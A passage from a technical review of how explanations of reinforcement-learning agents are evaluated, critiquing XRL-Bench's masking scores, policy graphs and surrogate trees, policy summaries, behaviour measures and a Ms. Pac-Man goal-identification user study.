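| Integrated Gradients | 0.808 / 0.688 | 5.930 / 4.375 | 0.654 / 0.311 | 3.104 / 1.738 |
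| SARFA | 0.952 / 0.665 | 4.953 / 5.169 | 0.503 / 0.569 | 2.598 / 2.671 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.951 / 0.680 | 4.847 / 5.528 | 0.411 / 0.569 | 2.568 / 2.639 |
| TabularLIME | 0.954 / 0.274 | 6.179 / 3.755 | 0.646 / 0.329 | 3.017 / 2.038 |

TabularLIME now leads in four of the eight comparisons, and TabularSHAP in one. In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP has by far the best AIM and AUM, but noise on the features it ranks least important changes the output more (0.522) than noise on those it ranks most important (0.452). TabularLIME's PGI and PGU are close to the best, but its AIM is the worst, and masking the features it ranks most important preserves the action more often (0.613) than masking those it ranks least important (0.564).

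The benchmark reports no random control, although *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing explainers in masking tests with both a random ranking and the best ranking from a brute-force search. Part of the random control can be worked out from the definitions, because the top k and bottom k features of a random ranking are both random sets of k features, so AIM and AUM have the same expected value. An explainer whose AIM is higher than its AUM must therefore have done worse than a random ranking on at least one of them. The same reasoning applies when PGU is higher than PGI.

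By this standard, six of the seven explainers failed on AIM or AUM in Flappy Bird. Xiong and colleagues also highlight this result, though their text reverses the two scores. SARFA and perturbation saliency failed on PGI or PGU in three of the four environments, and TabularSHAP failed in Cart Pole. The brute-force control would also take little compute, because Cart Pole's four features have only 16 possible masked combinations per state and Flappy Bird's 12 features have 4,096.

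On images, DeepSHAP had the best AIM and PGU in both games, but GradientSHAP or Integrated Gradients did best on the remaining scores. In Pong, AUM ranged only from 0.148 to 0.169, so masking even the least important pixels usually changed the action. Picking one of Pong's six actions at random would match the original action about 17 per cent of the time. AUM can hardly separate good maps from bad ones when nearly any masking disrupts the policy.

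The methods rank differently again on stability. DeepSHAP had the lowest RIS in Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and Pong; Integrated Gradients had the lowest in Cart Pole and Breakout; and TabularSHAP had the lowest in Dunk City Dynasty. Scores ranged from 13.7 to 54.7 in Cart Pole and from 2.6 to 6.4 in Lunar Lander. Some of that difference may be due to the formula, which divides by the original attribution. If a feature's attribution rises from 0.001 to 0.011, its relative change is 10, even though the absolute change is too small to matter to a reader.

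### Zero is a measurement

Xiong and colleagues adapted AIM and AUM from a test for text models that replaces words with zeros. Text models commonly use zero to mark an empty position, so replacing a word with zero is a reasonable way to remove it. In Cart Pole, zero is a real measurement, which can mean that the pole is upright or that the cart is in the middle of the track. Replacing a value with zero therefore gives the policy false information instead of withholding information. Xiong and colleagues' definition allows other replacement values, but they used zero throughout and did not test whether the choice affects the ranking.

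The example policy shows how the replacement value could affect the result. Suppose the pole leans right (3) and is not turning (0), so the total is 3 and the policy pushes right. Masking the rate of turn with 0 changes nothing, so the feature counts as irrelevant under AIM. If the tester instead draws the replacement from stored states, where −2 and 2 are equally common, the total becomes −3 or 9 and the action changes half the time. The rate of turn now counts as important, although the policy and the state are the same.

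This problem is stranger in Dunk City Dynasty, where some features are categories, such as a player's identity number. An identity number of zero may refer to another player or to no player at all.

Zero masking also pushes the policy towards a default action. Once every feature is zero, the policy receives the same input for every state, so it always takes the same action. In Cart Pole, a balancing policy pushes each way about half the time, so the default will match roughly half of the stored actions. In Flappy Bird, the stored policy does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so the default will match about 91 per cent of the stored actions if it is to do nothing and about 9 per cent if it is to flap. Xiong and colleagues blame this imbalance for the other explainers' poor results in Flappy Bird and credit TabularSHAP with overcoming it. The default action could account for some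 of the same pattern, and a test with a different replacement value would help to separate the two effects.

Evidence from images suggests that the choice of replacement value matters. Huber and colleagues found that changing it could make one of the best saliency methods for Ms. Pac-Man score worse than random. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran the same kind of test on image classifiers, using zeros and random noise as replacements, and calls the test's assumptions about the distribution of inputs one of its most fatal flaws. *IBO* (2024) tried a more realistic replacement, using an image generator to fill hidden regions of tissue microscope images with plausible healthy tissue. The resulting ranking of explainers was much closer to a reference ranking than those from the usual replacements. However, the reference was a set of overlap scores,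 so it may partly reflect where people expect the evidence to be.

An agent tester could draw replacements from stored states instead of training an image generator. As with Shapley values, the tester would have to choose between drawing the hidden features independently and matching them to the visible ones. Beechey and colleagues prefer matching because independent draws can produce impossible states, and they think a policy's response to such a state can't be interpreted. A ranking that holds under both ways of drawing replacements would be more convincing than one obtained with zeros alone.

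### What TabularSHAP explains

TabularSHAP explains its decision trees, which may rely on different inputs than the policy does. In the example of the cart with two identical gyroscopes, the policy uses only the left gyroscope, but the trees can imitate every push by using the one on the right. TabularSHAP will then name the wrong sensor. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the method explains the policy indirectly, and they take its results as evidence that the approach is feasible. They do not report how often the trees choose the same action as the policy.

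AIM and AUM do offer some protection because they run the original policy, not the trees. Masking the right gyroscope would leave the policy's action unchanged, so TabularSHAP would lose points. Its high scores are therefore evidence that it often finds features that change the policy's action when set to zero.

Xiong and colleagues attribute its average results on PGI and PGU to the uncertainty that noise introduces, and say that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical framework. This explanation is unconvincing because setting a feature to zero is also a perturbation, and usually a larger one than adding noise. They also cite the low scores of SARFA, perturbation saliency and TabularLIME as evidence against perturbation methods, although TabularLIME ranks first most often on PGI and PGU.

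A more likely reason is that the scores measure different outputs. The trees learn only which action the policy took, and AIM and AUM count only whether that action changes. PGI and PGU measure how much a number changes, and scores of around 5 in Lunar Lander suggest that for the deep Q-networks this number is an action value. A feature can affect an action's value without affecting which action is chosen, as with the displayed score in Ms. Pac-Man. A method that ranks such a feature last does well on AUM, because masking the feature leaves the action unchanged, but badly on PGU, because adding noise to the feature changes the value. This could produce the reversal in Cart Pole, though confirming it would require measuring the gap between the two actions' values.

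Xiong and colleagues also suggest that TabularLIME does well on PGI and PGU because it measures the response of the same action as those scores do, while perturbation saliency and SARFA also take the other actions into account. TabularLIME therefore does well partly because it resembles the test. Masking with zero may favour Integrated Gradients in the same way if its baseline is all zeros, a common choice. For a policy that adds up weighted features, Integrated Gradients would then give each feature an attribution equal to the drop in the total when that feature is set to zero. In the first cart example, it would give 6 to the rate of turn and −1 to the lean.

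The tester also has to decide how to rank negative attributions. The lean counts against pushing right, so it ranks second if the tester ignores the signs and last if the tester keeps them. XRL-Bench calculates every score both ways and reports the better result. Xiong and colleagues correctly reason that strongly negative features can be critical to a decision, but this scoring rule gives methods with signed attributions two attempts, while SARFA and perturbation saliency get only one because their numbers are never negative. As described, it also lets a method use one ranking for AIM and another for PGI. A person reading the explanation has to choose one ranking without knowing which will score better. It would be fairer to fix the ranking rule for each explainer in advance or to publish both results.

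### One state at a time

All five scores concern single states, so none of them measures what happens after the action changes. If masking makes the policy push the cart left once by mistake, the policy may correct this on the next step, or the pole may fall. AIM counts both cases as one changed action. It also gives the same weight to states where either push is harmless as to the few where the wrong push ends the episode.

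In Beechey and colleagues' terms, the scores test explanations of behaviour rather than of outcomes. *BXRL* (2026) recommends looking beyond a single state and action when tracing behaviour to training data, partly because some behaviours, such as overtaking another car, span many states.

One alternative is to keep the mask on while the agent plays. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test that removes the features or moments identified as critical by an explanation and measures how much the agent's performance drops. Saulières describes a version for Connect Four by Wäldchen and colleagues, in which an agent sees only the squares the explainer marks as important, and the score depends on whether the agent still wins. Such tests measure how masking affects the agent's results, but after its first mistake, a masked agent may reach states it never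 met in training, and its later failures may have little to do with the features it used in normal play.

The stored states cause a milder form of the same uncertainty. They come from games played by the trained policy, so XRL-Bench evaluates explanations in states the agent usually visits. Successive states within a game are also very similar, so the 125,228 stored states of Cart Pole provide much less evidence than the same number of independent states would.

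### The unavailable skill in Naraka: Bladepoint

Xiong and colleagues also used TabularSHAP to find a fault in bots that NetEase trains for the commercial fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. Engineers wanted the bots to follow an attack called LeftAttack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, as expert players do, but the bots usually used LeftAttack twice before ShengLong.

The engineers first looked at which features led the bots to use ShengLong across many games. The top five were whether the skill was available, where the bot was in a sequence of combined attacks, whether its health was high, whether another skill was available and whether the opponent was on the ground. Xiong and colleagues say that this matched human intuition and confirmed that the policy was working normally overall. But agreement with intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, and at this stage the engineers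 had learned nothing about the fault.

They then examined one game in which a bot used LeftAttack at steps 10 and 11 and ShengLong at step 12. According to TabularSHAP, the main factor against using ShengLong at step 11 was that the state listed the skill as unavailable. The engineers traced this to a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the software did not register that the bot was still on the ground, so it wrongly marked the skill as unavailable. After they fixed the bug, the bots learned the combination.

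This is good evidence that an explanation can be useful in practice. The engineers confirmed the explanation by finding and repairing a fault outside the policy, after which the unwanted behaviour disappeared. But it is a single case that Xiong and colleagues chose to report, with no comparison. An engineer who read the state at step 11 might have noticed that the skill was marked as unavailable, although TabularSHAP made this easier by putting it at the top of a long list. We also can't tell from this case whether the method ranks less obvious causes correctly.

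### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Fuxi AI Lab's *XRL-Bench* project page has leaderboards, but they repeat the original paper's numbers and include no explainers beyond those in the paper. A later benchmark, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), treats SHAP as useful but potentially noisy evidence.

The closest thing to a successor would turn the NetEase case into a controlled experiment. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose EvalXRL in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. They would deliberately break an agent and give it to a coding program built on a language model, which would use one explainer as often as it likes within a budget, then repair the agent. One planned fault is a sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. Another is an agent trained to control traffic lights in quiet periods and then used at rush hour. The score is

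repair score = (P after repair − P broken) / (P intact − P broken)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where P is the agent's performance. Each explainer's main result is its repair score minus that of the same coding program working without an explainer. If the intact agent earns 200 points, the broken one 50, the agent repaired with an explainer 170 and the agent repaired without one 140, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, and the explainer gets credit for 0.2. A second control gives the program a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and explainer.

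The EvalXRL proposal cites XRL-Bench as an example of measuring fidelity, an approach it describes as equating understanding with building a simpler model that gives similar results. That description fits TabularSHAP better than it fits the benchmark's scores, which come from intervening on the original policy. The important difference is that EvalXRL would measure usefulness rather than fidelity. An explanation might help with a repair without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example.

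A faithful explanation could also do harm. Rachum and colleagues predict that for at least one combination of explainer and fault, the program will do worse with the explainer than without it, because an accurate report of a symptom may distract from the cause. A method with excellent AIM and AUM could still have this effect, since neither score measures whether the important features are related to a fault.

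EvalXRL is still a design and has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a coding program may read explanations differently from a person, and may recognise standard faults from its training without an explainer. The score would also depend on how well someone has packaged the explainer's instructions and examples. To find out how much of the score comes from the explainer itself, Rachum and colleagues propose comparing a detailed package with a minimal one for the same method.

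## Running the explanation of a whole policy as an agent

Some explanations describe what an agent does in every state instead of why it took one particular action. They can be decision trees trained to imitate the policy, short programs or graphs of typical situations. Such an explanation gives an action for every state, so a tester can run it as an agent and compare its actions, the states it reaches and the reward it earns with the original policy's. Unlike XRL-Bench's scores, which each cover one state, this test includes what happens after a mistake. TabularSHAP's trees also imitate a policy, so a tester could run them the same way.

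### A policy graph for Cart Pole

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, ran this test on Cart Pole, where an episode succeeds if the pole stays up for 200 steps. They used Hayes and Shah's 2017 method, which describes each state by 10 yes-or-no statements, called predicates, such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is near the middle". They ran each trained agent for 2,000 episodes. For every combination of predicates that occurred, the resulting policy graph stores how often the agent took each action and which combination came next.

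A user can query the graph with three questions. For "What will you do in this state?", it returns the most frequent action. For "When do you take this action?", it lists the states where that action is most likely. For "Why didn't you take this action here?", it finds similar states where the agent usually takes the action and reports which predicates differ.

Hayes and Shah checked the answers against sentences written by human experts. Climent and colleagues point out that sensible answers may have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, so they built a second agent that queries the graph with the first question at every step and carries out the answer.

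In many episodes, this agent dropped the pole or ran off the track. Climent and colleagues concluded that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving under it. They added two predicates for this case, one for each side, and the graph then balanced the pole well. Comparison with the experts' sentences had not revealed this problem.

The printed definitions cast some doubt on this diagnosis. The original predicates already cover every case where a leaning pole is turning, so the new ones can apply only when its rate of turn is exactly zero, which almost never happens with unrounded measurements. The code may have used a wider range than the paper gives, or something else may have improved the graph.

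For the main comparison, they trained 15 agents at each of seven training lengths, from 10,000 to 70,000 steps, and made a graph for each of the 105 agents. They also tested mixtures of two policies, in which one of the two was picked at random to act at each step.

| What chose the actions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Original network | 78.65% |
| Policy graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, half the time each | 72.95% |
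| Network or random pushes, half the time each | 5.54% |
| Random pushes | 0.00% |

The mixtures test whether the graph's choices are compatible with the network's. The network could not keep the pole balanced when half the pushes were random, but it could when half came from the graph. Random pushes are an easy control to beat, however. Another competent balancing policy might mix with the network just as well without resembling it. A harder control would replace each agent's graph with one made from a different agent. If the success rate stayed the same, the graphs would describe how to balance a pole in general, not how each agent does it.

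### Equal reward, different behaviour

The networks and the graphs had nearly identical success rates overall, but their rates differed with the length of training. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graphs succeeded in more than 80 per cent of episodes, while the networks stayed below 80 per cent at every training length. Since the overall averages are so close, the graphs of the longer-trained agents must have done worse than their networks. A graph that balances better than its agent may be a good controller, but it leaves out some of the agent's mistakes, which engineers often want explained.

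The cart's movements differed more. All the policies faced the same random starting positions, so Climent and colleagues could compare them episode by episode. The correlation between the network's average cart movement and the graph's was only 0.26. For the pole's movement it was 0.55, perhaps because any successful policy has to keep the pole nearly upright, however it moves the cart.

Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy but may not explain individual episodes precisely. This conclusion is fair because the graph treats leans of 1 degree and 11 degrees as the same situation. The graph also failed more often than the network early in an episode, which they attribute to this loss of detail when the pole is far from upright. They tested only the first question. Even if a graph predicts the usual action correctly, the reason it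 gives in answer to the third question can be wrong, because the network may not use the researchers' predicates at all.

### Small errors in long episodes

Climent and colleagues decided against comparing the two policies action by action, since a coarse description is bound to disagree with the network in some states. Many other studies report exactly that comparison, and a high figure can be misleading. Suppose a surrogate matches the policy on 98 per cent of steps and its errors are independent. The chance that a 200-step episode contains no disagreement is

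0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 per cent. The average episode contains four disagreements. For half of all episodes to contain none, the surrogate would have to match the policy on about 99.65 per cent of steps.

Real errors are rarely independent. If they all occurred in one episode out of 50, the other 49 would match perfectly and the agreement rate would still be 98 per cent. The rate also does not distinguish a harmless disagreement when the pole is near upright from one that drops the pole.

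The agreement rate also depends on which states the tester uses. The simplest way to build a surrogate, called behaviour cloning, is to record the states the original policy visits and train the surrogate to copy its actions there. Testing the surrogate on more of those states won't reveal the further errors it makes once a wrong action leads it to different states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let J be a policy's expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the surrogate's error rate in the original's states. Then

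J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because a longer episode has more steps at which the first error can happen and more later steps that the error can affect. With T = 200 and ε = 0.02, the last term is 800. The total cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound gives no guarantee even with 98 per cent agreement.

The bound describes the worst case, but cases nearly as bad do exist. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence and each output depends on the one before. During training, the learner always sees the correct previous output. When it runs on its own, it sees its own previous output, so an error persists until a second error happens to reverse it. The expected number of mistakes is

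T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε + 1/2

For T = 200 and ε = 0.02, this comes to about 88, compared with 4 if each error affected only its own step.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It lets the surrogate act, records the states the surrogate reaches, and asks the original policy what it would have done in them. It adds these examples to the training data, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process. If ε is now the error rate in the surrogate's own states, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the original policy takes over afterwards, the bound becomes

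J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + uTε

With u = 1, the last term is 4 instead of 800. In a task where one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

A tester can report two rates of agreement between the surrogate and the original agent, one for the states the original visits and one for the states the surrogate visits. The first shows whether the surrogate describes the agent's normal play, and the second helps explain why the surrogate fails when it runs on its own. Low agreement in the states the surrogate visits should not count heavily against the explanation if the original never enters them, because the original's actions there may be arbitrary.

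### Agreement and winning in StarCraft II

VIPER, an extraction method, adapts DAgger by giving more weight to states where a bad action would do more harm. The weight is the gap between the state's value and its lowest action value. In states where no action would do much harm, the weight is near zero, so VIPER puts little emphasis on copying the policy there.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that such methods pursue reward instead of fidelity. VIPER's weighting makes sense for building a controller that works, but someone who asks what the agent does in an ordinary state may get the wrong answer. Their own method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

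η(π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²

where π(a|s) is the probability that the original policy takes action a in state s, π̃(a|s) is the surrogate's probability, and η sets how much fidelity counts.

The tests used battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent controls three marines in the smaller battle shown here and eight in the larger one. Agreement is the share of actions on which the surrogate matches the original policy.

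| Surrogate | 3 marines: agreement | 3 marines: win rate | 8 marines: agreement | 8 marines: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

With three marines, FIPE's tree matched the original far more often than the other trees did, which supports the method. With eight marines, the surrogates' agreement with the original ranged only from 76.5 to 79.1 per cent, but their win rates ranged from 0.7 to 78.8 per cent, and the one with the highest agreement won less than a quarter of its battles.

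The choice of states used to measure agreement could explain this. As written, Liu and colleagues' formula averages agreement over the states that the original policy visits, so it would miss a surrogate's errors in states that the original avoids. The surrogates may also differ in how serious their errors are. Measuring agreement over the states that each surrogate visits would help separate these possibilities.

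Win rate can't replace agreement either. The support vector machine, which chooses actions by drawing boundaries between groups of examples, won most often with eight marines but differed from the original on 23 per cent of actions. Liu and colleagues also measure overall performance by averaging agreement and rescaled reward. A surrogate could raise that average by playing well in ways the original does not.

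Liu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the results of two systems doesn't establish that they reach those results by the same process. On the cart with two identical gyroscopes, a tree that reads the wrong gyroscope would agree with the policy completely unless one of them failed, so the tester would have to make one fail deliberately to expose the difference.

### Policies rewritten as programs

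A distilled policy can also take the form of a program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print an example for Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From the car's position p and velocity v, the program calculates a score for each action and takes the one with the highest:

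push left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

push right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At position −0.5 with a velocity of 0.05 to the right, the scores are −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so the program pushes right. At 0.07, the highest speed the game allows, "no push" scores slightly higher, 1.05 to 1.01. Anyone can find this oddity with a calculator, but the program can't show whether the original network also stops pushing at top speed.

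Kohler and colleagues distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. Policies trained by behaviour cloning earned less reward than those trained with DAgger, probably because cloning uses only states the expert visits. In simple control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the expert's reward. On simulated robots and Atari games, they earned less than the expert on average, and none of them solved the submarine game Seaquest.

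They then wrote the policies out as plain Python without loops or array operations, to compare different kinds of policy fairly. They used the time each program took to choose an action as a stand-in for how hard a person would find it to work out one action, and the program's size in bytes as a stand-in for how hard the whole policy would be to read. The two measures can rank policies differently. A large tree is quick to run because each decision follows only one branch, but it may take longer to read than a tiny network.

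These figures help people choose a policy they can read and use in place of the network. They are much weaker evidence that the program explains the network, because the study measures reward and complexity but not how often the program and the expert choose the same action. The complexity measures are also only indirect evidence of how easily people can read the programs, although Kohler and colleagues found that they broadly agreed with earlier user studies.

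### Summaries and what they select

A summary shows clips of the agent itself, so every action in it is real, but the choice of clips can still mislead. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes the goal as choosing the states and actions that best describe the policy. HIGHLIGHTS instead selects states by importance, meaning the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), HIGHLIGHTS keeps a fixed number of clips while the agent plays and replaces the least important one when a more important state appears. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state with the most similar one already selected, which leaves room for less important but different situations.

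A summary shows what a policy does in only some states, so running it as an agent requires guessing what the policy does in the rest. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, automated that guess in two ways. Imitation learning extends the displayed actions to other states. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward the agent seems to be pursuing and predicts its actions from that. The reconstruction was worse when they selected a summary for one method and reconstructed the policy with the other. Their human participants also appeared to reason differently depending on the context, which suggests that no single summary can be best for every reader.

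In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) describe a problem with how users compare agents by their summaries. Two driving agents may both rate the approach to a highway exit as important, and both may take the exit correctly. Their summaries will then look alike even if one of them drives badly the rest of the time.

The definition of importance also affects what users see. Some versions of HIGHLIGHTS use the gap between the best and second-best actions, as in this example with three actions.

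| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.9, 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | 10, 7, 6 | 4 | 3 |

The original definition selects state A, where one action is disastrous. The other selects state B, where only one action is really good.

Amitai and Amir instead look for states where two agents choose different actions. Their program follows one agent and checks what the other would do in each state. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the program compares the values of the states the two agents reach. It shows users the disagreements with the largest differences in value, then repeats the process with the agents' roles reversed. In a user study, people identified the better agent significantly more often with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. However, because the summaries focus on disagreements, two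 agents that nearly always act alike could appear to have little in common.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) provides direct evidence that selection can mislead. In the study, 77 people watched clips of three agents playing Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. One agent was optimised for the game, one had limited perception and one was afraid of water. Participants rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table gives the distance between their relative ratings of the agents and the agents' actual relative performance, from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (maximum difference).

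| Clips shown | Reaches advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Difficult moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Favourable and difficult moments | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |

People who saw common situations judged the agents' relative levels perfectly but were badly wrong about which ones needed help. Rare situations had the opposite effect. Combining opposite kinds of clip worked much better, but variety alone didn't, as a summary with one clip of every kind scored 0.52 and 0.24. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single technique gave a correct picture of all the agents. For example, the agent that avoided water seemed from the summaries to need practice everywhere, although its main difficulty was jumping onto logs in the river.

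Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the selections, so they apparently had little sense of when the clips were misleading. The exact distances are less certain because they come from one game and because each participant saw the three agents side by side, which may have influenced the ratings.

*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) selects whole episodes for a summary. It scores each episode by multiplying each state's importance by an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal, then averaging the results. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, the five highest-ranked episodes earned an average reward of 207.13. Ranking by the usual gap in action values selected episodes that earned 116.87 and ran until the time limit.

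Clifford and colleagues count this as a success because their goal is to find and explain optimal behaviour. But the episodes may not be representative, because they came from all stages of training, and so from many successive policies, and choosing the best hides how often the agent failed. The researchers also forced the agent to take a different action at each point in the selected episode. In the episode chosen by the usual gap, some of the alternatives turned out better than the agent's own choices. They regard this as a flaw in the explanation, but the explanation could equally be correct in showing that the agent had chosen badly.

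### Defining a behaviour as a number

An engineer often wants an explanation of a recurring habit, such as driving too close to other cars. One action is too little to show a habit, and a tree of the whole policy contains much that has nothing to do with it. *BXRL*, published in March 2026, proposes that researchers first define the habit as a behaviour measure

m: Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The function m takes a policy and returns one number, which is higher the more strongly the policy exhibits the behaviour. Someone can then ask why m(π) is high.

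The paper's worked example concerns collisions on a simulated highway. Its researchers picked six situations in which a driving agent had moved left, moved right or accelerated and then crashed two steps later, with two situations for each action. The measure averages the probabilities that a policy will take the same actions there:

m(π) = ⅓ [P(left) + P(right) + P(faster)]

Each P is the average over the two situations for that action. If a policy's averages are 0.7 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.9 for faster, its collision score is 0.6. Because the six situations are fixed, researchers can calculate the score without running the policy on the road. The score also changes smoothly with the network's weights, so researchers can use gradients to trace what raises or lowers it.

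People usually ask why an agent did one thing instead of another, and *BXRL* expresses this contrast as a subtraction. To compare two actions in the same situation o, the measure is

m(π) = π(faster | o) − π(slower | o)

If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the result is 0.5. To compare two situations, the measure subtracts the probability of an action in the second from the probability of the same action in the first. If the agent accelerates with probability 0.7 behind another car and 0.9 on an empty road, the difference is −0.2, so the other car makes the agent somewhat less likely to accelerate.

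So far, the researchers have built a highway simulator that supports behaviour measures and tracked the collision score through one training run. In that run, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right. It later sped up and crashed more often, because it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes. The researchers got this explanation by looking at the rewards, and had not yet implemented any method for explaining a behaviour measure. They describe how three existing methods could be adapted to do so, including the Shapley calculation for an agent's performance, and leave user studies to future work.

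The main difficulty is choosing the situations. *BXRL* describes a measure of overtaking that checks whether the agent changes lanes 20 metres behind another car. An agent that waits until 10 metres would get a low score, although it overtakes just as often. Another policy might never reach the chosen situation in normal driving, so its action there could be meaningless. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, which a simple measure does not capture. The collision score has a similar weakness, because a policy could avoid all six errors and still crash elsewhere.

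Behaviour measures could improve tests of surrogates. A decision tree might match a driving policy on 98 per cent of recorded states but brake much less often when close behind another car. Measuring how often each brakes in that situation would reveal the difference. The comparison would still miss any new situations that the tree's own errors led it into, so the tester would also have to let the tree drive.

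## Asking people to identify an agent's goal from its explanation

A decision tree can reproduce a driving policy exactly and still be useless to an engineer who can't follow it. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether they learn anything from it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the same game for different rewards, then showed people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing.

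Earlier user studies mostly asked people to predict an agent's next action. Towers and colleagues argue that this leaves out the agent's goal, which matters because training rewards an agent for what it achieves over a whole episode.

### Four agents in one maze

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. Eating an energy pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, which lets the player eat them too. The researchers trained a separate deep Q-network for each of four goals.

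| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

No human player would choose the last goal. The researchers included it because engineers who debug an agent need to recognise irrational as well as sensible behaviour.

The study compared four explanation methods. Dataset Similarity Explanation plays a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training. TRD Summarisation presents the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps in text and a chart. SARFA produces a saliency map for the choice of action, and Optimal Action Description states the agent's next action in a sentence.

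The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions per method by choosing one of the four goals. The questions used 20 game screens, and the researchers generated an explanation of every screen for each of the four agents, so each goal was the right answer equally often for each screen. Someone who ignored the explanations would be right 25 per cent of the time on average, however well they knew the game.

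### Accuracy and confusion

| Method | Goals identified correctly | Participants with at least 3 of 4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation (video) | 53.0% | 44 |
| TRD Summarisation (expected rewards) | 34.9% | 9 |
| Optimal Action Description (next action) | 28.7% | 8 |
| SARFA (saliency map) | 22.5% | 5 |

If all 100 participants had guessed, about five would have got at least three of the four answers right. Only the videos produced accuracy clearly above chance for every goal. Even with the videos, people often confused goals that lead to similar play. For the agent trained to eat dots, participants chose pills and ghosts 46 times and dots only 41 times.

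The videos had an advantage because a viewer can see what the agent eats. Their success shows that footage of an agent's behaviour helps people infer its goal, but it doesn't show that this method of selecting footage is good. To test the selection method, the researchers would have needed a group that watched randomly chosen clips of the same agent.

The expected rewards helped participants identify mainly one goal. Only the agent trained to lose a life expected negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs. They identified it 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 per cent for the other three goals.

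With the next-action descriptions, people identified the survival agent's goal most often, 46.5 per cent of the time. But they chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers, or 36 per cent. People who chose "survive" that often without looking at the explanation would have been right on 36 per cent of the survival questions, so a preference for the answer could account for about half of the apparent improvement over chance. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

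With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

| Agent's goal | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues infer that people consistently misread the maps because they and the network disagreed about which features matter for a goal. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone had guessed, each goal's most common answer would have been wrong about three times in four, so all four would have been wrong with a probability of about

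(3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.32

The answers for the agent trained to lose a life are better evidence that people misread the explanations. Of 100 answers, 37 named dots as the agent's goal, compared with the 25 expected from guessing. However, the full table has 16 counts, and one of them could be that high by chance.

The result also does not show that SARFA's maps were unfaithful. A map may correctly highlight a ghost because the ghost affects the agent's next move, but the agent could be fleeing the ghost, hunting it or trying to get caught. SARFA explains a single choice of action, which may not be enough to identify a goal.

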